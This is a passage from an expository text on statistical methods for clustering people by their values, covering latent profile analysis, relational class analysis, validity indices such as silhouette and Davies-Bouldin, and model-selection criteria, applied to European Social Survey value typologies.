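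The model fits groups shaped like ellipses whose axes run parallel to the value axes. An ellipse can be wider on one value than on another, but it can't tilt, because a tilt would mean that values are correlated within the group. Some versions also require every group to have the same variance on a given value. The default settings of the program Mplus impose this restriction, and Schmidt and colleagues used them in one analysis. Their other analysis used Bayesian methods and let each group have its own variances.

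Fitting a bell curve to each group also assumes that ratings within a group are spread symmetrically around their average. Ratings often pile up near the top of the scale, and two overlapping bell curves fit that lopsided distribution better than one. A second group may therefore reflect only the lopsided shape of the ratings.

### Expectation-maximisation

The usual way to fit the model is with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. It starts from a guess, then alternates between working out who probably belongs to which group and calculating the groups' means and variances, because each calculation needs the result of the other.

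In the expectation step, the algorithm uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that each person belongs to each group:

P(group k | x) = πₖ × pₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼ × pⱼ(x)

Here pₖ(x) is the density of the person's profile in group k, the product of bell curves above. In the maximisation step, the algorithm re-estimates each group's share, means and variances from everyone's scores, weighting each person by their probability of belonging to the group.

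Suppose the current estimates for Ada's example are two groups of equal size, with means of (5.67, 2) and (2, 5) and a variance of 1 on both values. A seventh person, Gus, answers 4 for security and 3 for stimulation. The expectation step gives him a probability of 0.89 of belonging to the security group and 0.11 of belonging to the stimulation group. In the maximisation step he counts as 0.89 of a person in the security group's average, whereas k-means would count him as a full member. The average moves to about (5.3, 2.2).

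Each group's share of the population affects the result. If the stimulation group held 80% of the population, Gus's probability of belonging to the security group would fall to 0.67, even with the same answers and group means. Under the model, he would be somewhat more likely to be an unusual member of the common group.

The model assumes that each person belongs wholly to one group, and the soft memberships express uncertainty about which one. Gus's 89% is the probability that he belongs to a group, not the share of him that does. Mixed-membership models drop this assumption and let a person belong partly to several groups. Magun and colleagues used both the probabilities and a single label for each respondent's most likely class. The label discards the uncertainty, so Gus and Ada would get the same label.

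k-means is close to a limiting case of this procedure. If all groups have equal shares and the same variance on every value, and that variance shrinks towards zero, the membership probabilities approach 0 or 1 and each person goes to the nearest mean.

Like k-means, expectation-maximisation improves its fit at every round but can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. This problem tends to grow with the number of groups. For the Mplus analysis, Schmidt and colleagues used 500 random starts for models with 3 to 7 groups, 1,500 for 8 to 17 groups and 2,000 for 18 to 20. They also required that at least two starts reach the best solution found.

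### Adding a factor for response style

A latent profile model has no place for somebody who gives high answers to everything. It can only put such people in a group of their own, so groups often differ in how high their members answer as well as in what they value. A factor mixture model gives each person a position on a continuous scale, called a factor, in addition to their hidden group. In the simplest version,

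score on a value = group's mean for that value + person's factor score + error

In the previous section, two people answered 6, 5, 6, 5 and 4, 3, 4, 3 to questions about security, freedom, care and success. Because they have the same priorities, the model could place both in a group with means of 5, 4, 5, 4 and give them factor scores of +1 and −1.

In 2014, Magun and colleagues used a "method factor" and fixed all of its loadings, the numbers that multiply the factor in each question, at 1. A habit of answering high therefore raises a person's position on every question by the same amount. These positions lie on an underlying scale, so the factor shifts the answers themselves only indirectly.

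This correction, like centring, adjusts for how high people's answers are overall, but not for how widely they spread. Magun and colleagues had centred the scores in the earlier six-class analysis, yet the classes still differed greatly in spread. Scores in the largest class, with 38% of Europeans, were on average 0.7 points from the respondent's own mean, compared with 1.5 points in another class, with 9%. The researchers accept that these two classes probably have distinct response styles. They argue that the answers also reflect people's values, because a habit of giving extreme answers can't explain which values a person rates above their own average and which below. This is a fair defence of the direction of people's preferences, but it doesn't show that weak and strong preferences are different value systems.

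Factor mixture models can also have loadings that vary from value to value. The factor can then represent a real dimension of values, such as openness versus conservation, and people in the same group can differ along it. This relaxes local independence, but it also means that the groups and the factor can explain the same correlations. A model with a flexible factor may need only one or two groups where a latent profile model needs six. The number of groups thus depends partly on how much continuous variation the researcher allows within each group.

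### Q methodology

Ordinary factor analysis groups questions that people answer alike. In the 1930s the British psychologist William Stephenson proposed swapping the rows and columns of the data table to group people who answer alike. His approach, Q methodology, is common in studies of opinions on a particular subject, such as a local planning dispute.

Participants sort a set of statements, often between 30 and 60, onto a grid that runs from "most disagree" to "most agree". The grid has a fixed number of places in each column, with few at the ends and many in the middle, so everyone's scores have the same average and spread. This removes differences in how high or how extremely people answer, along with any real differences in how strongly they care.

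The researcher then calculates the correlation between every pair of people's scores across the statements. Suppose people sort the ten Schwartz values by giving +2 to one value, +1 to two, 0 to four, −1 to two and −2 to one. If two people's sorts differ only in that one person gives benevolence +2 and security 0 and the other reverses those scores, their correlation is 0.67.

Factor analysis of these correlations yields a few factors, each representing a typical way of sorting the statements. A person's loading on a factor shows how closely their sort resembles it. When the factors are uncorrelated, the loadings reproduce the correlations between people's sorts. For example, if one person has loadings of 0.8 and 0.1 on two factors and another has 0.7 and 0.2, the model implies a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58 between their sorts.

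Q methodology gives each person a loading on each factor. To form groups, the researcher sets a threshold, counts those above it on one factor as its members, and averages their sorts to describe the shared viewpoint. Someone with loadings of 0.6 on two factors combines both viewpoints, and someone with low loadings on both shares neither. The method assumes that each sort is a weighted sum of a few typical sorts, which allows people to lie anywhere between them. Participants are usually few and chosen for their variety, so the number who load on a factor is weak evidence of how common the viewpoint is in the population.

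If two people sort the statements in exactly opposite orders, they load on the same factor, one positively and one negatively. Q researchers usually read this as two opposed viewpoints and describe them separately.

### Grouping people by how they connect their beliefs

Some sociologists prefer to group such opposites together. In *Mapping Shared Understandings Using Relational Class Analysis* (2011), Amir Goldberg argued that people can share an understanding of a subject without sharing opinions about it. Sharing an understanding means agreeing on which things go together and which are opposed. A conservative and a progressive who both see every political issue as part of one left–right conflict share an understanding of politics, but someone who sees immigration and healthcare as unrelated questions does not share it with them.

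Two invented respondents, Ines and Jon, rate tradition, conformity, stimulation and self-direction from 1 to 6. Ines answers 6, 5, 2, 1 and Jon answers 1, 2, 5, 6. The Euclidean distance between them is 8.2 out of a possible 10, so any method that groups people by position tends to separate them. But both give similar ratings to tradition and conformity, and rate stimulation and self-direction at the opposite end of the scale. Relational class analysis puts them together because it groups people by how their answers relate to one another.

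The method compares two respondents using a measure called relationality. It first rescales all answers to run from 0 to 1. For each pair of questions, it then finds the gap between each respondent's two answers. The score for that question pair is 1 minus the difference in the size of the two gaps, made negative if the gaps run in opposite directions. Relationality is the average score over all question pairs. For Ines and Jon, every gap has the same size but the opposite direction, so their relationality is −1. The method ignores the sign and treats them as a perfect match. A third respondent, Kim, who answers 4, 3, 3, 4, is a distance of only 4.2 from Ines, but their relationality is about 0.07.

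The algorithm then treats the respondents as a network, in which the strength of the tie between two people is the size of their relationality. It divides the network into groups to maximize modularity, which measures how much stronger the ties within groups are than they would be if the same total strength were spread at random. This division also determines the number of groups, so the researcher doesn't specify it.

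In *Improving the Measurement of Shared Cultural Schemas with Correlational Class Analysis*, Boutyline (2017) accepted Goldberg's aim but objected to his measure, relationality. He used an example from Goldberg's paper, in which listeners rate seven kinds of music from 1 to 5. One listener answers 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 3, 3 and another answers 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 5, 5. The second pattern is the first turned upside down, with the gaps doubled. Goldberg described the two as following the same logic, but their relationality has a magnitude of only about 0.3, hardly more than the 0.2 between the first listener and one with an unrelated pattern.

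Boutyline proposed that two people share a schema, or way of connecting beliefs, exactly when one person's answers are a linear transformation of the other's (Y = kX + b, where k is not zero). The absolute value of the ordinary correlation equals 1 in exactly this case. It is 1 for the two listeners and 0.25 for the unrelated one. His version of the method, correlational class analysis, therefore replaces relationality with absolute correlations and sets those that are not statistically significant to zero.

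Boutyline compared correlation and relationality on 5,000 simulated data sets whose true groups he knew. Correlation was more accurate in 88% of them and relationality in 5%. These simulations followed his linear definition, which favours correlation, so he also tried data that violated it. When the transformations were curved, correlation still did better in 94% of runs, but its median accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Correlation seems to be the better measure but not a reliable one when people's beliefs are connected in more complicated ways.

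The choice of measure also affects results on real data. Goldberg found three classes in the musical tastes of 1,532 Americans surveyed in 1993. Correlational class analysis of the same answers gave four. Two resembled Goldberg's, and the other two replaced his third, which had opposed highbrow to lowbrow music.

Correlation measures answers from each person's own average, so it ignores the point at which agreement turns into disagreement. *Finding Patterns of Meaning* (Cuerno, Galaz-García and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this weakness with two respondents. One somewhat agrees with two conservative statements and strongly agrees with a third. The other somewhat agrees with the same two but somewhat disagrees with the third. On a scale from 1 to 7, their answers are 5, 5, 7 and 5, 5, 3. The correlation is −1, which the method counts as a perfect match, although one respondent supports all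 three statements and the other rejects one. Correlation is also undefined for a person who gives the same answer to every question.

Cuerno and colleagues instead compare people by whether their answers switch between support and rejection from one question to the next. In 1,000 simulated data sets, their method found the right number of groups 93% of the time, while the existing methods never did. But they had modelled those data sets on the example that motivated their method, and the method's lead narrowed in more varied simulations.

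A more basic limitation of all these methods is that they can put people with opposite value systems in the same class, as they do with Ines and Jon. Such a class is not a value group in the ordinary sense. Its average profile would be 3.5 on every value, which describes neither of them. Relational methods can show whether people see the same conflicts among values, but a planner who wants to know what people would choose needs to group them by position.

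### k groups from any data

A method set to find k groups returns k groups on any data. The six people from the first section have scores for security and stimulation that run evenly along a line from (6, 1) to (1, 6). With k = 2, k-means can cut this line in the middle, and with k = 3, it can return three neighbouring pairs. Ward's method will build a complete tree from the same people. The averages of the clusters will differ clearly, and a researcher could easily name the clusters.

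A large reduction in W is poor evidence that the groups existed before the clustering, because W can fall almost as much when people divide less naturally into groups. In this example, W is 35 with everybody in one cluster, 8 with two clusters (a fall of 77%) and 3 with three (a fall of 91%). For Ada and her five companions, who divide more naturally into two sets, the corresponding reductions are 83% and 91%.

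Probabilistic models can also produce groups when the data have no real ones. Schmidt and colleagues fitted latent profile models with every number of groups from 3 to 20 and got a set of profiles each time. Methods that maximise modularity determine the number of groups automatically, but even a random network has some division that scores higher than leaving it whole.

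## What makes a value grouping well separated, and how many groups are there?

K-means, Ward's method and latent profile analysis return groups from any data, so a researcher has to judge the groups afterwards. The usual standards are cohesion, which is how alike the members of a cluster are, and separation, which is how far apart the clusters are. Adding clusters generally improves cohesion and reduces separation. Splitting a cluster in half, for example, makes the members of each half more alike, but the two halves lie side by side. If every person were a separate cluster, cohesion would be perfect, but the clusters would not summarize the data.

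Several indices combine both standards in one number. Statisticians call them internal indices because, as *Establishing Validity for Distance Functions and Internal Clustering Validity Indices* (2025) explains, they need only the data and the grouping, without a list of correct answers. They take no account of what the scores measure. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) uses two of them on data about software speed, and the same formulas serve for values. (Work that learns value groups from people's choices has its own measures, representativeness and conciseness.)

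### Four indices worked out on six people

Suppose six people rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 9, and their scores are 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. The obvious grouping puts the three low scorers in one cluster and the three high scorers in the other.

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed an index that first scores each person separately. Let a(i) be the average distance from person i to the other members of their cluster, and b(i) the average distance from person i to the members of the nearest other cluster. The person's silhouette is

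s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

The person who answered 3 is on average 1.5 from the other two low scorers and 5 from the high scorers, so their silhouette is (5 − 1.5)/5, or 0.7. A silhouette near 1 means the person is much closer to their own cluster than to any other, 0 means they lie between two clusters, and a negative value means they are closer to another cluster than to their own. The mean silhouette over all six people is 0.77.

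The Dunn index divides the smallest distance between two people in different clusters by the largest distance between two people in the same cluster. Here the index is 4 (from 3 to 7) divided by 2 (from 1 to 3, or 7 to 9), which is 2.

The Davies-Bouldin index compares each cluster with the neighbour it is hardest to tell apart from. If Sₖ is the average distance of cluster k's members from its centre, and Mₖₗ is the distance between the centres of clusters k and l, then

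DB = (1/K) × Σₖ max over l ≠ k of (Sₖ + Sₗ) / Mₖₗ

In the example, the points in each cluster are an average of 2/3 from their centre and the two centres are 6 apart, so DB is (2/3 + 2/3)/6, or about 0.22. Lower values are better. Some programs use the root-mean-square distance instead of the average, which would give 0.27, so published values are comparable only if the researchers used the same version.

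The Calinski-Harabasz index compares the variation between clusters with the variation within them:

CH = [B / (K − 1)] / [W / (N − K)]

W is the sum of squared distances that k-means minimises. B is the sum, over clusters, of the cluster's size times the squared distance from its centre to the overall average. N is the number of people and K the number of clusters. In the example, B is 54 and W is 4, so CH = (54/1)/(4/4) = 54.

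The table compares this grouping with one where the six people answer 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and we split them between 3 and 4.

| Index | Better when | 1, 2, 3 and 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette (mean) | Higher, at most 1 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Dunn | Higher | 2 | 0.5 |
| Davies-Bouldin | Lower | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | Higher | 54 | 13.5 |

All four indices are worse for the evenly spaced people, as they should be.

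To choose the number of clusters, the researcher runs the algorithm with several values of K and keeps the one with the best index. Rousseeuw illustrated this with ratings from a political science class in Belgium, whose students judged how different twelve countries were from one another. With two clusters, one contained the Western and most of the developing countries, and the other contained China, Cuba, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and India. The mean silhouette was 0.28, but India's was −0.04, which means it would have fitted slightly better in the first cluster. With three clusters, India joined Brazil and Zaire, and the mean rose to 0.33, the highest for any number of clusters from 2 to 12.

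### Why a good index is weak evidence of groups

The six evenly spaced people don't form separate groups, yet their mean silhouette of 0.51 is higher than the best result for Rousseeuw's countries. A larger sample doesn't fix this problem. If a very large population is spread evenly along a line, cutting it in half gives a mean silhouette of 0.63, and cutting it into thirds gives 0.59. A researcher who picked the number of clusters with the highest silhouette would therefore report two groups, even though the population has no separate groups.

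The silhouette cannot be used to identify a single group as the best result, because b(i) requires a second cluster. The other three indices have the same limitation; Calinski-Harabasz, for example, would divide by zero. All four can only be used to compare divisions with each other, so deciding whether to divide people at all requires a comparison with undivided data. One option is to generate artificial scores with no groups, cluster them in the same way, and see whether the real data give a clearly better result. The gap statistic does this for W. Its value depends on how the artificial data are distributed, since real scores can differ from an even spread in many ways unrelated to groups.

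A single unusual person can also produce a very high score. In another of Rousseeuw's examples, seven identical objects and one distant outlier give a mean silhouette of 0.88, so he warns against taking a high average at face value. The Dunn index is even more sensitive to one person, because it depends on only two distances. If a seventh person answers 5 and joins the low scorers in our first example, the Dunn index falls from 2 to 0.5, while the mean silhouette falls from 0.77 to 0.61.

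*Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) notes that the silhouette, Calinski-Harabasz and Davies-Bouldin indices all give better scores to convex clusters, meaning clusters without bends or hollows. *Composite Silhouette* (2026) adds that clusters of very unequal size can distort an average silhouette. Value groupings often have this imbalance, with one large group of people who have no marked priorities and several small groups with strong ones. Because the average is taken over people, the large group can hide how well or badly the small ones are separated. A single number that combines cohesion and separation also hides how a grouping does on each, and *Absolute indices for determining compactness, separability and number of clusters* (2025) proposes a separate index for each.

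In *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025) tested 26 validity indices on 16,177 artificial data sets with known groups. They used eight algorithms to divide each data set in many ways, then checked whether each index ranked the divisions by their similarity to the known groups. The silhouette and Calinski-Harabasz indices were among the best overall. They found no scenario in which they would recommend Dunn or Davies-Bouldin over the alternatives. The choice of algorithm affected the indices' performance more than the data did, so they advise choosing an index to suit the algorithm. They suggest the silhouette, among others, for k-means and Ward's method, and Calinski-Harabasz for Gaussian mixture models, the family that includes latent profile analysis.

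This advice is useful to someone who already believes that there are groups. But every data set in the benchmark contained groups, all roughly blob-shaped, and Simpson and colleagues left out about 11.5% of the data sets in one test because no algorithm had divided them well enough. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often data without groups produce a good silhouette.

### Assignment entropy

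Latent profile analysis gives each person a probability of belonging to each group, so researchers can also ask how certain these assignments are. For one person with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the uncertainty is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

which is 0 when one probability is 1, and ln K when all are equal. The statistic that the program Mplus reports under the name "entropy" reverses this and puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

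entropy = 1 − (average H over all people) / ln K

High entropy therefore means certain assignments, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. Gus has probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11 for the two groups, so his H is 0.35. If everybody had the same H as Gus, the entropy would be 0.50.

*The Relationship Between Self-Concept Clarity and Meaning in Life Among Adolescents* gives the rule of thumb that an entropy above 0.8 means more than 90% of people are in the right group, and an entropy below 0.6 means more than 20% are in the wrong one. The rule is rough. If everyone were like Gus, the entropy would be 0.50, but only 11% of people would be expected to be in the wrong group. The "right" group is also only right according to the model, which assumes that the groups exist.

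Dividing by ln K makes entropies hard to compare between models with different numbers of groups. If each person has a 50% chance of belonging to each of two groups, the entropy is 0 in a model with two groups, 0.67 with eight and 0.77 with twenty, even though the assignments are equally uncertain in all three.

High entropy can arise without groups because the model assumes local independence, meaning that values are uncorrelated within a group. Suppose that one score makes group A twice as probable as group B. Ten independent scores like this would give odds of 1,024 to 1. If the ten scores largely repeat each other, as scores for neighbouring values partly do, the correct odds are much closer to 2 to 1, but the model still multiplies the scores' odds as if they were independent. It will then assign people to groups with near certainty even if their values vary along a smooth gradient.

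High entropy doesn't establish how many groups there are. *Latent Profile Analysis of Resilience, Peer Victimization, and Friendship Quality Configurations* reports four groups of Chinese adolescents with an entropy of 0.985, close to the maximum. Yet two tests of whether two groups fitted better than one were not significant (both p-values were about 0.33). These results don't rule out four groups, since a two-group model can be poor even when more groups exist, but they give a reason for doubt that the entropy alone would not. The entropy may be high because one group held 85% of the sample, which could make most people easy to classify with certainty.

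### Penalties for extra groups

A model with more groups can always fit the observed scores at least as well, just as a curve with more bends can pass closer to a set of points. Past some number, the extra groups fit accidents of the sample, which is called overfitting. The two most common safeguards add a penalty for complexity:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood, or how probable the observed scores are under the model, p is the number of quantities the model estimates, and n is the number of people. A lower AIC or BIC is better. With ten values and the same variances in every group, each new group adds 11 quantities: ten means and the group's share of the population. This adds 22 points to the AIC penalty whatever the sample size, and 11 × ln n points to the BIC penalty, or 76 points for 1,000 people.

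AIC and BIC also measure different things. *Predictive Evaluation of Human Value Segmentations* (Albers, Mørup and colleagues, 2022) explains that AIC estimates how well the model would predict new data. BIC approximates the probability that the model is true, assuming that one of the candidate models is true. If people lie on a continuum, no candidate in a latent profile analysis is true, and BIC can only select the number of groups that best approximates the continuum at that sample size.

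Likelihood-ratio tests check whether going from K − 1 groups to K improves the fit more than chance would if K − 1 groups were enough, instead of subtracting a penalty. The Vuong-Lo-Mendell-Rubin test, which *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* describes in a slightly adjusted form, uses a formula to approximate the improvement expected by chance. The bootstrap test instead generates many artificial samples from the fitted model with K − 1 groups, fits both models to each, and counts how often the improvement is as large as the real one. This takes far more computing. In simulations by the psychometrician Karen Nylund and colleagues, which Albers and colleagues cite, the bootstrap test recovered the number of groups best, followed by BIC. The simulated people came from groups, so we can infer little from this result about continuous data.

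A significant test result means that K − 1 bell curves of the assumed shape don't describe the scores adequately. The cause may be another group, a lopsided distribution, or a correlation between values that the model doesn't allow. All of these criteria compare one grouped model with another, so a low AIC or BIC doesn't show whether a continuous model would do better. Psychologists designed taxometric tests to answer that question.

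In practice, the criteria often give different numbers of groups. *Uncovering Heterogeneity in the Measurement of Psychological Well‐Being in Non‐Western Culture* fitted models with two to five groups to the answers of Ghanaian undergraduates. Entropy was highest for three groups, AIC and BIC were lowest for five, and the researchers chose four as a compromise. In *Subgroups of non-suicidal self-injury in a large diverse sample of online help-seekers*, AIC and BIC were still falling at eight groups, the largest number tried, but the researchers chose four because they were the easiest to interpret clinically. I find it hard to object to such choices as summaries, but the reported number of groups is partly a judgement about what readers can use.

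### Would another sample give the same groups?

If a grouping reflects more than the accidents of one sample, a fresh sample should give much the same groups. Researchers rarely have a second survey, so they resample the one they have, drawing respondents at random, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the original. They cluster the new sample and match each original cluster to the most similar new one. One measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of people in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them. If the original cluster was Dee, Eve and Fay, and the new one contains only Dee and Eve because Fay is now in another cluster, the index is 2/3. Averaging the index over a hundred or so new samples shows which clusters keep their members.

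A cluster that disappears whenever the sample changes is not worth interpreting, but a stable cluster may still be arbitrary. If people's value scores form a long, smooth cloud, k-means with two clusters will split it across the middle in nearly every sample, because that split lowers W the most. In a round cloud, the direction of the split would vary between samples, so stability depends partly on the cloud's shape.

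A common check is to rerun the algorithm on the same people from different random starts. Albers and colleagues fitted each of their models five times and found slight differences in cluster sizes. This tests whether the algorithm settles on the same solution, but not whether the same clusters would appear in other samples. Comparing sizes also can't show that two solutions match, because clusters of the same size can contain different people.

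### Predicting held-out answers

Another approach is to hide some respondents from the algorithm and see how well the groups predict their answers. Suppose two groups of equal size answer two yes-or-no questions. In the first group, 90% say yes to the first question and 20% to the second. In the second group, the figures are 30% and 80%. The probability that a new person answers yes and then no is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.39, under the grouped model. A model without groups, which used only the overall shares of 60% and 50%, would give 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, so the grouped model better predicts a person who answers this way. The model's predictive score is the average logarithm of such probabilities over all the hidden people, and it falls if extra groups only fit chance patterns in the sample.

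Albers and colleagues applied this to 51,641 people from 29 countries in the fourth round of the European Social Survey. They reduced the answers to the 21 value portraits to yes or no, counting everything from "very much like me" to "a little like me" as yes. They then fitted their models to 80% of the respondents and predicted the answers of the other 20%, trying 5, 10, 20 and so on up to 70 clusters. Standard latent class analysis predicted best at around 20 clusters and then got worse. A Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible groupings instead of using only the best one, improved until around 30 and then stayed level.

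Grouping people by country, region or age predicted their answers clearly better than random groups did, but grouping by gender did not. Five latent classes predicted better than 29 countries, and better than k-means or Ward's method with many more clusters. The comparison with k-means and Ward's method is a little unfair, because the predictive score uses the same kind of probability that latent class analysis is designed to maximise. The comparison with countries is more informative, because it shows that people's answers have a good deal of structure that nationality does not capture.

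The twenty clusters are hard to interpret as twenty kinds of people. Seven of those in the Bayesian version together held only 3.6% of respondents. The coding also left little room for differences in priorities, since 87% of all answers counted as yes, and respondents in the largest cluster said yes to nearly everything. Held-out prediction protects against overfitting, but we would expect 20 groups to predict better than 5 even if there were no distinct types, because approximating a smooth distribution well also takes many groups.

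### Outside variables

If value groups matter, they should be related to things the algorithm never used, such as political attitudes. Mutual information measures how much knowing a person's group tells us about another category, such as their vote:

MI = Σ p(x, y) × ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the share of people who are in group x and vote for party y. MI is 0 if the votes are the same in every group. Because small samples and many groups raise it by chance, researchers subtract the amount expected by chance and rescale the result so that perfect agreement is 1:

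AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − expected MI)

H(X) and H(Y) are the uncertainties of the two classifications, calculated in the same way as assignment entropy. Suppose a large sample has two value groups of equal size. In one, 70% vote for the left and 30% for the right, and in the other the shares are reversed. This adjusted mutual information is then only about 0.12, although most people would call the difference in voting large.

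The denominator also affects the choice of K. If we randomly split each group in half, the four groups predict votes exactly as well as the original two, but H(X) doubles and AMI falls to about 0.06. AMI therefore peaks when more groups would improve prediction too little to offset the increase in H(X), and the peak doesn't mark a natural boundary.

### Eight profiles in the European Social Survey

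Schmidt and colleagues applied nearly all of these criteria to one data set on human values, so their study is a good test of how far the criteria agree. They used the eighth round of the European Social Survey, keeping the 41,293 of 44,387 respondents who had answered all the value questions. They converted each person's 21 answers into scores for the ten values by confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates an underlying score from several related answers. They did not centre the scores or add a method factor.

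Schmidt and colleagues then fitted models with 3 to 20 clusters in two ways. The maximum-likelihood version finds the parameters that make the data most probable. The variational Bayesian version estimates a probability distribution over parameter values. They scored this version by the evidence lower bound, which is a lower bound on how probable the model as a whole makes the data and which penalizes complexity.

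| Criterion | Result for 3 to 20 clusters | Number suggested |
|---|---|---|
| AIC and BIC | Still falling at 20 | More than 20 |
| Bayesian lower bound | Still rising at 20 | More than 20 |
| Bootstrap test | Significant at every step tested | At least 20 |
| Vuong-Lo-Mendell-Rubin test | First not significant at 9; significant again at 11, 12, 14, 15 and 16 | 8, if one stops at the first failure |
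| Davies-Bouldin index | Lowest at 8 with both methods | 8 |
| Highest correlation between two profiles | Jumps from below 0.7 to above 0.9, at 7 clusters (maximum likelihood) or 6 (Bayesian) | 6 or 5, if near-duplicates count as one |
| Entropy (maximum likelihood) | Rises from 0.865 to about 0.91, levelling off at 16 | None clearly |
| AMI with nine outside variables | Mostly peaks or levels off between 5 and 10 | 5 to 10 |

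The sample size explains much of the first row. Going from 19 to 20 clusters improved the fit term in BIC by about 5,810 points, while the penalty increased by only 117. The improvement grows in proportion to the number of respondents, but the penalty grows with the logarithm of that number. With 400 respondents, the same improvement per person would total about 56 points, less than the penalty of 66, so BIC would favor 19 clusters over 20. In a survey this large, even very small departures from a simple model are detectable, so BIC will keep favoring more groups if the model is slightly wrong.

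The reported entropy rises with the number of clusters, which suggests better separation, but mostly because its formula divides by ln K. Without that division, the average uncertainty about a person's cluster grows from about 0.15 with three clusters to 0.21 with eight and 0.26 with twenty.

The cluster profiles explain the jump in correlation. With three clusters, one scored high on every value, one scored low on every value, and one scored high only on conservation and self-transcendence, which Schmidt and colleagues call a social focus. Five clusters added a personal focus, high only on openness to change and self-enhancement, and growth, high only on openness to change and self-transcendence. After that, the new clusters were mainly weaker or stronger versions of old ones. The eight-cluster solution had strong and moderate forms of social focus, personal focus and growth, along with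 the high and low clusters. Because correlation ignores level and spread, the strong and moderate forms of a pattern count as nearly identical.

### Is eight a finding or a choice?

Schmidt and colleagues define the optimal number of clusters as one that is statistically justifiable and substantively meaningful. They point out that earlier studies usually settled on three to five clusters and may have missed patterns that the data could support. In their results, the three-cluster solution consisted mostly of people who scored high or low on everything. With more clusters, those two groups shrank and patterns that fit Schwartz's circle emerged. The two estimation methods gave similar profiles at eight clusters. With the Bayesian method, seven of the nine outside variables levelled off at eight or nine clusters. Attitudes and opinions generally levelled off there, while demographic variables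 levelled off at five.

These are good reasons to use eight clusters to describe Europeans' values, especially for someone interested in attitudes, but they are weaker evidence that Europeans fall into eight distinct groups. The Vuong-Lo-Mendell-Rubin test gives eight only under the convention of stopping at the first non-significant result, and going by the last significant result would give sixteen. In the maximum-likelihood version, the Davies-Bouldin index was nearly as good at 4, 5, 9 and 20 clusters as at eight. The Bayesian version had a much clearer minimum at eight, which is the strongest statistical evidence for that number. But the Davies-Bouldin index is one of the two that Simpson and colleagues recommend against, and it would have a minimum somewhere even if there were no groups. The agreement between the two methods is also not fully independent confirmation, because both fit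 a latent profile model to the same people and assume that values are uncorrelated within each cluster.

Sample size and readability are sensible practical reasons to limit the number of clusters, but they don't show how many distinct groups exist. With 14 or more clusters, the smallest maximum-likelihood cluster held 1% of the sample or less, at most about 410 people. Few readers could keep twenty profiles in mind.

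The number of groups depends most on how response style is handled. When Schmidt and colleagues centred the scores, the data supported fewer clusters, and they note that the earlier European study, which used a method factor, also found fewer (five). They argue that removing response style is debatable, because a habit of answering high or low may itself distinguish people. But if a value system is the relative importance of values, clusters that score high or low on everything are hardly value groups, and the strong and moderate forms of a pattern may differ only in response style.

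## Which groups appear when people and countries are surveyed?

The sociologists Vladimir Magun and Maksim Rudnev used k-means to sort respondents to the European Social Survey into four value groups. With Peter Schmidt, they later sorted a similar set of respondents into six groups, and then into five. All three groupings use the same 21 portraits, so they differ mainly because of the statistical methods.

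### Six groups of Europeans

The six-group version covers 61,299 people in 33 countries, most of whom answered in 2008 or 2009. Magun and colleagues centred the scores, fitted latent profile models and weighted each country by its population, so that the classes would describe Europeans in general.

| Class | Share | Openness to change or conservation? | Self-transcendence or self-enhancement? |
|---|---|---|---|
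| 1 | 10% | Openness, moderately | Self-transcendence, strongly |
| 2 | 9% | Conservation, strongly | Self-transcendence, strongly |
| 3 | 15% | Conservation, weakly | Self-transcendence, strongly |
| 4 | 38% | No preference | Self-transcendence, weakly |
| 5 | 23% | Conservation, moderately | Self-transcendence, moderately |
| 6 | 5% | Openness, moderately | Self-enhancement, weakly |

Magun and colleagues expected some classes to have weaker priorities than others, but they did not expect the largest class, class 4, to have the weakest. Its members rated all 21 portraits much alike. The researchers suspect that many of them put little effort into answering, which survey methodologists call satisficing. Class 4 members spent an average of 63 minutes on the main questionnaire, compared with 73 minutes for members of class 2, who had the most pronounced priorities. Young, educated men from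 big cities are also more likely to belong to class 4, and they may value their time more.

This evidence is weak. Members of classes 5 and 6 had clearer priorities than those of class 4 but took only two minutes longer. Class 2 includes many elderly people, who may need more time for any interview, and the recorded times leave out the value questions. Some members of class 4 may care about many things to a similar degree.

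### Five groups, after a correction for response style

Magun and colleagues (2016) asked whether class 4 would still appear if values were measured differently. They kept the questionnaire but accounted for response style with a method factor instead of centring. They sorted people from 29 countries into five classes, all of which have at least some priorities. *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans* (Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt, 2014) applied the same model to the 2008, 2010 and 2012 surveys, and the next table shows the shares it reported.

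| Class | Share | Compared with the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 15–16% | Least conservation and self-enhancement; fairly high openness and self-transcendence |
| Strong Social Focus | 17–19% | Most conservation and self-transcendence |
| Weak Social Focus | 26–29% | Least openness; fairly high conservation and self-transcendence |
| Weak Personal Focus | 22–24% | Least self-transcendence; fairly high self-enhancement |
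| Strong Personal Focus | 15–18% | Most openness and self-enhancement |

The two weak classes, made up of people with mild priorities, together include about half of all Europeans, so the new model has probably divided most of the old class 4 between them.

The class names can mislead because they describe how a class differs from the others, not what its members value most. About 40% of Europeans belong to the two Personal Focus classes, but in the six-class version, only 5% belonged to a class whose average member put self-enhancement above self-transcendence. Many people with a "personal focus" probably still care more about their friends than about getting rich, though by a smaller margin than other people.

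### Do the five classes reappear in later surveys?

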